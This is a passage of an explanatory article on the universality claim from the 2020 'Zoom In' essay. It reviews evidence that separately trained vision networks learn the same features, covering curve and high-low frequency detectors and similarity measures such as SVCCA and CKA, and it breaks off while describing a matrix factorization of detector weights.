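# The universality claim in "Zoom In": the original evidence that vision models learn the same features

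## What the 2020 essay claimed

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained artificial neural networks end up with the same internal parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The six authors worked at OpenAI. Their essay appeared on 10 March 2020 in the online journal Distill, as the first of a series of short articles on the inner workings of one image-recognition network. The journal's editors labelled the series "early stage exploratory research".

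Universality was the third of three claims, after the claims that features are the basic units of a neural network and that weights join features into circuits. All three were deliberately speculative. Olah and colleagues compared them with the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it was worth stating a strong version of an idea even if it might later prove false.

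### Neurons, features and circuits

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. A filter in the first layer is a small grid of numbers called weights. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A further step usually sets negative totals to zero. The result is a map of where in the image the filter matched. The second layer does the same to the first layer's maps, and so on up to the final scores. Training, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them slightly, over many passes through labelled photographs, in whatever direction reduces the classification error.

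A filter and its map together form a channel. Here, "neuron" means a whole channel, which is one detector applied everywhere in the image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) instead reserves "neuron" for the detector at a single position. The network that the series analyzed has around 10,000 neurons, counting each channel as one.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains that the weights between two hidden layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. The weights from one earlier neuron to one later neuron form a small grid of numbers. Activity in the earlier neuron at a given offset excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

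A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Often a single neuron represents a feature, but some neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several different features. One neuron in the network studied in the series, for example, responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues therefore defined features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. If the vector $a$ holds the activations of all the layer's neurons at some position, the direction $v$ has the value $v \cdot a$ there. A single neuron is a direction with one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. *Feature Visualization* gives an example of a direction that combines two neurons, one for black-and-white images and one for mosaics. The image that most strongly activates their sum is a black-and-white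 mosaic.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In one circuit, window detectors excite a car-detecting neuron from the upper part of its field of view, and wheel detectors excite it from the lower part. If the features are directions $n_1$ and $n_2$ rather than single neurons, the weight between them is $n_1 W n_2^T$, where $W$ is the matrix of weights between the two layers. A family is a set of neurons in one layer that detect the same thing in different orientations.

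### The networks and the photographs

Four networks carry most of the essay's evidence for universality:

- AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced, has five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters.
- VGG19 is the 19-layer member of a group of networks that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built from very small 3×3 filters.
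- InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a 22-layer network by Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It is the network that the series took apart neuron by neuron.
- ResNetV2-50 is a 50-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its own input. The "V2" marks a design from *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) that moves the nonlinear step ahead of the convolutions in each block.

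Researchers usually train such networks on ImageNet, whose 2012 competition version has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1000 classes, many of them animals and everyday objects. Places365 instead sorts photographs by scene, such as bedroom or rainforest. Its standard version has 1,803,460 training images in 365 categories (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2018, *Places*). The two datasets differ in both their pictures and the training task, though by less than the labels suggest. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained only to name scenes also develop object detectors, presumably because a bed is good evidence of a bedroom.

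### Several claims in one sentence

"Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks" is short enough to hide how much it covers.

Two networks can share a feature without sharing the circuit that computes it. Both might contain a car detector, for example, with one assembling it from wheels and windows and the other from headlights and number plates. Networks that share a circuit must also share its features, because a circuit includes its features. Evidence about circuits is therefore harder to get and more informative, and a finding about features alone leaves the circuit half of the claim untested.

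"Across models" and "across tasks" are also separate claims. Two models may differ only in their random starting weights, or they may have quite different architectures, but if both learned from ImageNet, they share the same photographs and labels, either of which could explain why they agree. Only a change of task or data can begin to rule that out.

Universality is also easier to expect in early layers than in deeper ones. Edges and curves appear in photographs of nearly anything, so most vision networks probably have some use for detecting them. A dog-snout detector, which forms in a deeper layer, is more useful for some training tasks than for others. A network trained on ImageNet has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog, while one trained on Places365 doesn't have to distinguish any.

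An older experiment gives some reason to consider shallow and deep layers separately. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) split ImageNet at random into two sets of 500 classes and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first one to seven layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other set of classes. With one or two copied layers, the new network did almost as well as one trained on those classes from the start. It did slightly worse with three and clearly worse with four to seven.

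Only part of that loss came from specialised features. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues froze layers copied from a network trained on the *same* classes, and performance still fell at the middle layers. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and the new upper layers could not fully relearn that fit. Specialisation was the main cause only at layers six and seven. The experiment also measures whether a feature is useful for a second task, which is slightly different from whether a network trained on that task would have learned it. Still, the experiment suggests that generalising from early layers to late ones is risky.

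### Gabor filters and the step beyond them

The argument for universality in the essay starts from the first layer, where there is little dispute. Networks trained on natural photographs learn Gabor filters there, and Olah and colleagues treated this as a widely accepted fact. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges. Mathematically it is a wave multiplied by a bell curve:

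$$g(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right)$$

Here $x'$ and $y'$ are the image coordinates after a rotation that sets the direction of the stripes, $\lambda$ is the spacing of the stripes, $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ set the size and elongation of the patch, and $\psi$ shifts the stripes sideways. Such a filter responds to edges or stripes of one orientation and roughly one width. Researchers can view these filters directly as small pictures, because first-layer weights apply to the red, green and blue values of pixels.

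Yosinski and colleagues remarked that first layers contain Gabor filters and colour blobs so reliably that people who see anything else suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. They noted the same filters in networks trained without labels, so universality in the first layer holds across some very different training objectives as well as across models.

Olah and colleagues then extended the argument to later layers. If one accepts that these layers contain meaningful features, they asked, "would it really be surprising for the same features to also form" there? And if several layers hold matching features, wouldn't those features naturally connect in the same ways? Both questions appeal to plausibility and depend on the essay's first claim. They give no reason to change their mind to a reader who doubts that later layers contain meaningful features.

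Using the first layer as the model case also has a problem, which became clearer two years later. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured how sensitive a first layer is to coarse and fine patterns. They took the principal components of small image patches, which for natural photographs correspond closely to different levels of detail. For each component, they calculated the root mean square of its dot products with all the filters in the layer.

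The list of these values, one per component, is the layer's energy profile. On three datasets, copies of one network with different random starts had profiles that correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, which fits the accepted view. But when Chowers and Weiss trained networks on random labels, which carry no information about objects, the profiles still correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels. Freezing the first layer at random values hardly hurt the performance of deep networks on a small-image benchmark. For a simplified linear network, they derived a formula in which the profile depends on the statistics of the image patches, the learning rate and the number of training steps, but not on the labels. The formula also fitted ordinary nonlinear networks well.

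First layers may therefore agree because gradient descent picks up the statistics of photographs, whether or not the resulting filters help with recognition. That would explain first-layer universality across tasks, but it would explain little about layer three, whose input is no longer pixels. Mixing the filters by any rotation leaves their energy profile unchanged, so two layers can have the same profile without sharing a single filter. Chowers and Weiss therefore explained the shared preference for intermediate detail, but not the striped shape of the individual filters.

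### What would count as proof

Researchers had already compared trained networks statistically and found correlated neurons and similar layers. Olah and colleagues called that work highly suggestive but did not consider it conclusive, because two different features can be correlated. For example, a neuron that detects fur texture and one that detects the body of a dog will both be active on most photographs of dogs, so a correlation computed over such photographs will pair them.

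"Zoom In" therefore called for researchers to characterize several features and then show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. Its treatment of InceptionV1 illustrates what characterizing a feature involves. Researchers generate an image from scratch, optimized to excite the neuron as much as possible, and check which real photographs excite it. They also test the neuron on artificial drawings, and rotate an image to see whether another neuron in the same family responds instead. Finally, they check whether the weights compute the feature in a sensible way, whether later neurons use it as expected, and whether handwritten weights can reproduce it. Several of these checks can distinguish a fur detector from a dog detector when correlation cannot, for example by testing the neuron on a drawing of fur with no dog in it.

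The standard of evidence is higher for circuits. Researchers would have to find analogous features over several layers in several models, and then show that the same structure of weights forms between them in each model. The essay doesn't say how many count as "several" or "many", or how to measure whether two detectors or two sets of weights are similar enough to be "analogous", and much of the later argument over universality is about these undefined terms.

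Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they had not met this standard: "the only evidence we can offer today is anecdotal". They had not yet put enough work into comparing networks. They had seen "a couple low-level features", curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in a range of architectures and in models trained on Places365. On that basis they suspected that the hypothesis was likely true, but they left open whether these features were the exception or the rule. Their suspicion went well beyond their observations, which concerned features near the input, and they had not compared circuits between networks.

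### Why it mattered to them

If universality holds in its strongest form, Olah and colleagues imagined, researchers could fill in a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise the same features from one model to the next. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of models that matter to society "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over and researchers must learn others afresh for each model.

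The group had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that was already six years old. Universality determines whether what they learned applies to vision networks in general or only to InceptionV1. Olah (2023) made the same point in *Interpretability Dreams*, writing that universality changes the value of studying a single model. He expected universality to be true "to at least some extent", which is a much weaker claim than a periodic table of features would require.

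Olah and colleagues did not think that circuits research would collapse if universality were false. It would if the first two claims were false, because without meaningful features or circuits there would be nothing to study. If only universality fails, a given network still has circuits, and researchers can still test their understanding of one by predicting what will happen when they edit its weights. The essay compares this to biology in a world where every species has its own unrelated set of organelles. Biologists there could still study cells, but they would probably stick to a few species they cared about, and little they learned about one would help with the others.

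## Comparing trained networks, 2015 to 2019

The earlier work that Olah and colleagues called suggestive consists of a 2015 search for matching neurons in separately trained networks, and comparisons in 2017 and 2019 of whole layers. In each case, researchers used the same basic procedure. They showed two networks the same images, recorded how strongly each neuron responded, and calculated how well the two records agreed. They didn't need to know what any neuron detects to do this calculation.

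### Matching neurons in four copies of AlexNet

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on ImageNet. All four used the same slightly modified AlexNet design and differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly. Li and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned the same features or different ones that worked equally well. They used "convergent learning" to mean that networks learn the same features, either neuron by neuron or as small groups of neurons that carry the same information.

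Their main measure was correlation. If a neuron in one network has activation $x$ and a neuron in another has activation $y$ at the same position in the same image, then

$$r=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu_x)(y-\mu_y)]}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation over the validation images. The value is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall in proportion. It does not depend on how large the activations are. A more general statistic, mutual information, gave much the same pairings.

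Li and colleagues paired neurons from the same layer of two networks in two ways. The looser way gave each neuron in the first network its best-correlated partner in the second, so several neurons could share a partner. The stricter way gave every neuron its own partner and maximized the total correlation. Both methods gave most neurons the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggested that networks may have different numbers of neurons for the same job. If one network has six face filters and the other has five, one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

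The best pairs were nearly perfect matches, but many neurons had no good match at all:

| Layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

A correlation threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since at that level one neuron accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. Only 8% of neurons in conv4 exceeded the threshold.

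A neuron with no single counterpart in another network might still correspond to a small group of neurons there. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, with a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes most of them to zero. In conv1, predictions that used an average of 4.7 neurons had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In conv2, predictions that used an average of 2.5 neurons had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372. A handful of neurons therefore did nearly as well as the whole layer, though this does not make the predictions accurate. Under the heaviest penalty, the conv2 error was 0.514. From conv3 onwards, predictions were poor even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the deeper features were unique to each network or their fitting procedure had failed.

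Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably but not others, which is mixed evidence for universality. The evidence is also narrow, because all the networks had the same architecture, dataset and task. They left other architectures and training data to future work.

### Comparing whole layers with SVCCA

Neuron matching can miss information that two networks share but divide up differently. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, therefore compared layers as wholes. They described each neuron by the list of its responses to a fixed set of images, and each layer by all the response patterns that weighted sums of its neurons can produce. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis, or SVCCA, then measures how well two layers line up:

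1. In each layer, find the directions along which activity varies most, and keep just enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. The rest are mostly noise.
2. Find the weighted sum in one layer and the weighted sum in the other that correlate best with each other. Then find the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the smaller layer runs out of directions.
3. Average the correlations of all the pairs.

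Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used SVCCA to find the directions that the two networks shared most strongly in a layer of 512 neurons. When they discarded everything in that layer except the first 25 of these directions, accuracy stayed almost the same without any retraining. Keeping randomly chosen neurons instead took far more than 25 to match that accuracy. The directions were also spread across many neurons, as even 100 well-chosen neurons could not preserve the accuracy that 20 directions gave.

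Two networks therefore seem to share much of what they use to classify. But this layer was close to the output, where two accurate networks must agree somewhat because both have to produce the right scores for the same ten classes. Agreement in the middle of a network would be more informative. Raghu and colleagues also compared an ordinary convolutional network with a residual one, and found that the lower layers were noticeably similar and the higher ones progressively less so.

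### A less favourable result

In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) set a stricter test. They counted a group of neurons in one network as matching a group in another only if weighted sums of each group could reproduce every neuron in the other, within a chosen error. To find the largest match in a layer, they started with all the neurons, removed any that the remaining neurons in the other network could not reproduce, and repeated this until there were none to remove. The similarity score is the fraction of neurons left.

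Wang and colleagues trained several copies of VGG and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the matching score was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. It was often higher near the input and output, which they attributed to the shared images and shared labels, respectively. Even in those layers, almost no single neurons or small groups matched. In one layer near the output, the smallest matching groups contained dozens of neurons.

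The two studies used very different thresholds, which may explain why this result looks hard to reconcile with the near-perfect pairs that Li and colleagues found. In one test near the input, Wang and colleagues allowed a 30% error, which means a single neuron would need a correlation of roughly 0.95 with its partner to count as a match. A neuron that was mostly but not quite the same in both networks would not count. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different things or their measure was poor.

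### CKA and the layer-identification test

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argued that the measures were at fault. Canonical correlation, the second step of SVCCA, gives the same score if one recombines a layer's neurons in any reversible linear way. Ignoring such changes makes the score useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are images, though it seems reasonable because the next layer's weights could undo them.

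A small case shows why. Recording three neurons on three images gives a 3×3 table $X$ with a row for each image, and doing the same for another network gives $Y$. Unless one of the tables is singular, the matrix $A = X^{-1}Y$ is a reversible recombination that turns $X$ into $Y$ exactly. A measure unaffected by such recombinations must therefore give $X$ and $Y$ the same score against any third layer, even if $X$ comes from a trained network and $Y$ is noise. Kornblith and colleagues proved this for any number of images.

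Convolutional layers reach that limit easily. If each position counts as a separate neuron, the first layer in the 2015 experiment produces 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 numbers per image. SVCCA avoids the problem only to the extent that its first step discards directions.

Their alternative was centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which starts from pairs of images. For each layer, one makes a grid whose entry for images $i$ and $j$ is large if the layer responds to them in a similar way. CKA measures how closely the two layers' grids agree. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations, with a row per image, a column per neuron and each column's mean subtracted, the linear version is

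$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer's activations, or multiplying all of them by the same number, leaves it unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does change it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, because networks with different random starts tend to agree on their high-variance directions, and canonical correlation gives those no more weight than the faint ones.

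To compare the measures, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was at the same depth. They excluded the output scores, which left nine layers to choose from, so a random guess would be right about 11% of the time.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
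|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, averaging squared correlations | 15.1% |
| SVCCA, averaging correlations | 9.9% |
| Canonical correlation, averaging squared correlations | 10.6% |
| Canonical correlation, averaging correlations | 1.4% |

CKA's advantage was specific to this kind of network. On Transformers trained to translate English into German, where there were far more data points than neurons, every measure did much better than chance, and canonical correlation was about as good as linear CKA. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar. It shows that CKA can rank layers correctly, but it doesn't show how much two matching layers have in common.

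CKA allowed comparisons between networks that differed in more than their random starting weights. When it was used to compare plain and residual networks of different depths, the layers matched up sensibly, and the extra layers of a deeper network seemed to fall between those of a shallower one. The other measures showed no such pattern. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones. This is some evidence for universality across tasks, although both tasks involve labelling small photographs. In the last layer before the output scores, the part that two CIFAR-10 networks shared had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes, which fits the suspicion that late layers are similar because the networks were trained on the same labels.

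### What a score of 1 leaves open

Two layers can have a perfect CKA score without containing the same neurons. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated neurons, $a$ and $b$, with equal variance, and another layer's neurons are $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Let $s$ be the sum of squares over the images, which is the same for $a$ and $b$. The numerator of CKA is then $2s^2$, and the denominator is $\sqrt{2}s \times \sqrt{2}s$, so the score is exactly 1. Yet the highest correlation between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. If $a$ detects curves and $b$ detects fur, each neuron in the second layer depends on both.

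Both layers contain the directions $a$ and $b$, so a defender of universality who treats features as directions could say that the layers share these features. But both layers also contain every mixture of $a$ and $b$, and CKA doesn't measure which directions the later neurons use. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites work that recasts many of these measures as comparisons of the best linear readouts from each layer. On that view, a high score means that similar information is available in both layers, but not that both networks have extracted the same features from it.

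### How far to trust the scores

CKA became the standard measure, but later work found several ways it can mislead. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorized random labels and one that was untrained. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, although the filters looked drastically different. Like the later first-layer study by Chowers and Weiss, this result is a reason not to assume that agreement between early layers means the networks learned the same useful features.

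CKA can also be low when little of importance has changed. Davari and colleagues shifted a trained network's activations for one class of images without crossing the boundaries between classes. As they increased the shift, CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to nearly 0, though the same linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations for one image out of ten thousand had the same effect if the shift was large enough.

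Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to produce patterns they chose for the CKA between its own layers, including a Christmas tree and a goblin. For these patterns, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, from 85.9% to 85.3%. These were deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues recommended using several measures together rather than abandoning CKA.

Unrelated layers don't score 0 on linear CKA. Two layers of independent random noise with as many neurons as images score about 0.5. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this baseline rises with the number of neurons relative to images. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further, because deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, they shuffle the images in one of the two sets of activations many times,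 recompute the score each time, and count only what exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, where uncorrected CKA had seemed to show that more capable models become more alike. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based only on which items are nearest neighbours in each model, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Their data don't bear directly on the 2019 experiments. Chance similarity could hardly explain identifying the right layer 99.3% of the time, but another result from 2019, that wider networks learn more similar representations, does need this check.

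Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no statistical correction can fully remove the bias from an estimate of CKA based on a limited sample of images and neurons. They studied a related distance whose square can be estimated without bias. Like CKA, this distance ignores rotation, so it would still be zero for the two rotated layers above.

Similar geometry also does not guarantee similar behaviour. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that, on ImageNet, measures of overall geometry gave models higher similarity scores on images they labelled differently than on images they labelled the same.

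Some of the early findings have held up under stricter tests. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews recent large comparisons of vision networks, including some that match individual neurons without allowing arbitrary rotations. Early layers still correspond best to early layers and late layers to late ones, and the neuron-level scores are well above chance. These scores are better evidence for universality than a high CKA, because layers that differ only by a rotation would not match perfectly neuron by neuron.

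### Correlated neurons that detect different things

Matching individual neurons still leaves the objection that Olah and colleagues raised with their fur and dog detectors. Suppose that researchers show two networks 1,000 image patches. A neuron in the first network detects dog bodies and fires on 100 of the patches. A neuron in the second detects fur and fires on the same 100 plus 20 more, which show cats and bears. If each neuron is simply on or off, their correlation is

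$$r=\frac{0.1-0.1\times0.12}{\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}\,\sqrt{0.12\times0.88}}\approx0.90$$

By the 2015 standard this is an excellent match, far above the threshold of 0.5. But one neuron detects dog bodies and the other detects fur, and the circuits that compute them could also differ, because a dog-body detector might need information about legs and posture that a fur detector doesn't.

A different mixture of images would help, but more patches of the same kind would not, because the correlation of 0.90 is accurate for the original mixture. If 100 of the 1,000 patches, instead of 20, showed furry animals other than dogs, the same two neurons would correlate at 0.67.

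## Curve and high-low frequency detectors in several networks, 2020 and 2021

Olah and colleagues worked out what particular neurons in InceptionV1 detect, then looked for the same kinds of neurons in other networks, rather than correlating neurons. They spent months on InceptionV1's curve detectors and far less time on the other networks.

### Seven arguments about ten neurons

InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. The group chose them as a test case because they fall between edge detectors, which most researchers accept, and detectors for ears or faces, which many doubt. Neurons that use curves to detect something else, such as a circle or a spiral, did not count as curve detectors.

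The essay gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves:

1. Images optimized to excite one of the neurons contain curves. The process starts from noise, so whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation. Curves still appear when researchers reward the process for producing varied images.
2. The ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Photographs that excite it moderately tend to contain flatter or slightly misaligned curves.
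3. The neurons respond as expected to drawn curves of many orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. They don't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. If one gradually rotates a photograph that excites one neuron, that neuron stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts.
5. The incoming weights amount to a readable method for detecting curves. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors. The weights from one of these to a mixed3b neuron of the same orientation form a 5×5 grid, in which the positive values trace out the curve. Simpler detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron along the same path.
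6. Later neurons that receive input from the curve detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles, spirals and rounded solid objects.
7. A network with handwritten weights can imitate the neurons.

For the seventh argument, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the responses of handmade and natural curve neurons to drawn curves in *Curve Circuits* and found them similar over a range of radii and orientations. Olah's conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), describe a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The handmade version was less robust than InceptionV1 to changes of colour and texture.

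Together, the arguments make it hard to claim that these neurons detect something that merely tends to appear alongside curves. Olah and colleagues conceded that a neuron might still respond to some other stimulus, but only rarely or weakly.

### Measurements on the curve detectors

Some of the work had to be done by hand, so the most detailed measurements cover only one of the ten, neuron 379. It fires in about 11% of cases across the dataset. Its average value is about −200 before the network sets negative values to zero, so it is usually well short of firing.

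Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. He had sampled equally from each range of activation so that rare strong responses were well represented. His four categories were curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The categories separated cleanly by activation, and the strongest responses came reliably from curves.

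Weaker responses were messier, and many came from images in which Cammarata had seen no curve. To find out why the neuron had fired, the group multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight to neuron 379, then generated a picture of what those contributions represented. Many of the pictures revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This is somewhat circular, since the correction to the human labels comes from the network under test. Many of the photographs that excite the neuron most are of clocks, and the same method showed that it was responding to the curve of the rim.

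How much the weak responses matter depends on how one counts them. Strong responses are so rare that they barely show up in a plot of how often each activation occurs. The group therefore also weighted each activation $a$ by its size, giving $a\,p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is its frequency. An activation of 600 then counts as much as an activation of 60 that occurs ten times as often. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of the neuron's expected activation. The group attributed the other 45% to labelling mistakes and noisy images. If they were wrong, nearly half of the signal the neuron passes on has little to do with curves.

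Drawings gave clearer results, because researchers know exactly what is in them. Some simple drawn curves raised the detectors' activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above their dataset average. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Two straight lines meeting at an angle produced some response, and rounding off the corner increased it, as expected of a curve detector. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons also leave gaps at some orientations, which Gorton (2024) later investigated with a different method.

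### High-low frequency detectors

Someone might guess in advance that a vision network would detect curves, but nobody in the group had expected high-low frequency detectors, which Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described in detail in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. "Frequency" here means how quickly an image's brightness changes from place to place, so fine texture has a high frequency and a smooth or blurred area a low one. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, respond when one side of their field of view has fine texture and the other side is smooth.

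Photographs that excite these neurons often show a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others have no such blur, including one of an MP3 player whose brushed metal case meets a shiny screen and one that contains the text of a watermark. Schubert and colleagues also generated artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered all 360 degrees.

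High-low frequency detectors probably help find the edges of objects. Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the overall strength of their weights from these detectors, and eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. One of the eight responds to vertical boundaries. It receives strong excitation from detectors with the fine texture on the left and from those with it on the right, which makes sense because an object can be on either side of its edge. Inhibition is useful too. Some neurons receive negative weights from the detectors where an object should continue without a break.

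This account of their use comes from reading weights, not from removing the detectors and measuring the effect on the boundary neurons. The high-low frequency detectors also feed neurons that respond to bumps, lines, curves and textures, so helping to detect boundaries may not be their only purpose.

### Where else the detectors appeared

The main cross-model evidence in "Zoom In" is a figure with images of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The text also lists InceptionV3, models trained on Places365 and plain convolutional networks that the group trained from scratch on ImageNet, without specifying which of the two families appeared in which of these additional models. Schubert and colleagues later extended the evidence for high-low frequency detectors.

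| Network | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Studied in detail | Studied in detail, including the circuit |
| AlexNet | Pictured in 2020 | Pictured in 2020 and 2021; circuit examined |
| ResNetV2-50 | Pictured in 2020 | Pictured in 2020 and 2021; circuit examined |
| VGG19 | Pictured in 2020 | Pictured in 2020 |
| InceptionV3 | Covered by the general statement | Circuit examined in 2021 |
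| InceptionV4 | Not reported | Pictured in 2021 |
| Models trained on Places | Covered by the general statement | Candidates in AlexNet, 2021 |
| Plain networks trained from scratch | Covered by the general statement | Covered by the general statement |

The 2021 examples are individual neurons, not weighted combinations chosen to resemble the originals. This makes them more specific evidence than a high CKA score, which two layers can reach without having any neurons in common. Schubert and colleagues also reported that each network's family of detectors covers all orientations. A complete set of rotated versions is much harder to explain as a coincidence than one similar neuron among hundreds.

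The detectors also appear at similar relative depths, measured as a layer's position divided by the number of layers. They are at about 33% in InceptionV1 and InceptionV4 and about 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. The comparison is imprecise because AlexNet has so few layers that a shift of one layer would change its figure by more than ten percentage points.

The evidence from networks trained on a different dataset is weaker. In AlexNet trained on Places, Schubert and colleagues found "candidate" detectors in three orientations, not a full family. InceptionV1's curve detectors slightly prefer short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and the group saw the same preference in curve detectors from many other models, including some trained on Places365. This suggests that the models learned the same feature, since two unrelated kinds of neuron would be unlikely to share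 this preference. Its cause is unknown. It may reflect something common in photographs, such as the spokes of wheels, or be a side effect of an easy way to build a curve detector.

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was "abysmal", because they had made no effort to tune it, but its mixed3b layer contained curve detectors and boundary detectors like those of InceptionV1. They counted this as a successful prediction. The curve detectors support universality because the design did not force the network to learn a curve as the pattern to rotate. The rotated sets themselves are not evidence for it, since the design required them.

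### The same circuit in four networks

The best evidence for the circuit half of the universality claim comes from high-low frequency detectors. A network could build one in at least two ways. It could combine several neurons that already respond to a contrast of textures in the same direction. Or it could take neurons that detect fine or smooth texture in any orientation and place the two kinds on opposite sides.

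To find out which method InceptionV1 uses, Schubert and colleagues simplified the weights with non-negative matrix factorization. This technique approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. Let $W_{d,p,c}$ be the weight from earlier neuron $c$ to detector $d$ at position $p$ in the detector's field of view. With two patterns, the approximation is

$$W_{d,p,c}\approx S^{H}_{d,p}\,C^{H}_{c}+S^{L}_{d,p}\,C^{L}_{c},\qquad C^{H}_{c},\,C^{L}_{c}\ge 0$$

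Each $C$ lists how much every earlier neuron contributes to one group. Each $S$ is a map of where that group excites or inhibits each detector. The method is "one-sided" because the contributions in $C$ must be non-negative, while the maps can have either sign. Each detector now has two maps instead of one for every earlier neuron.

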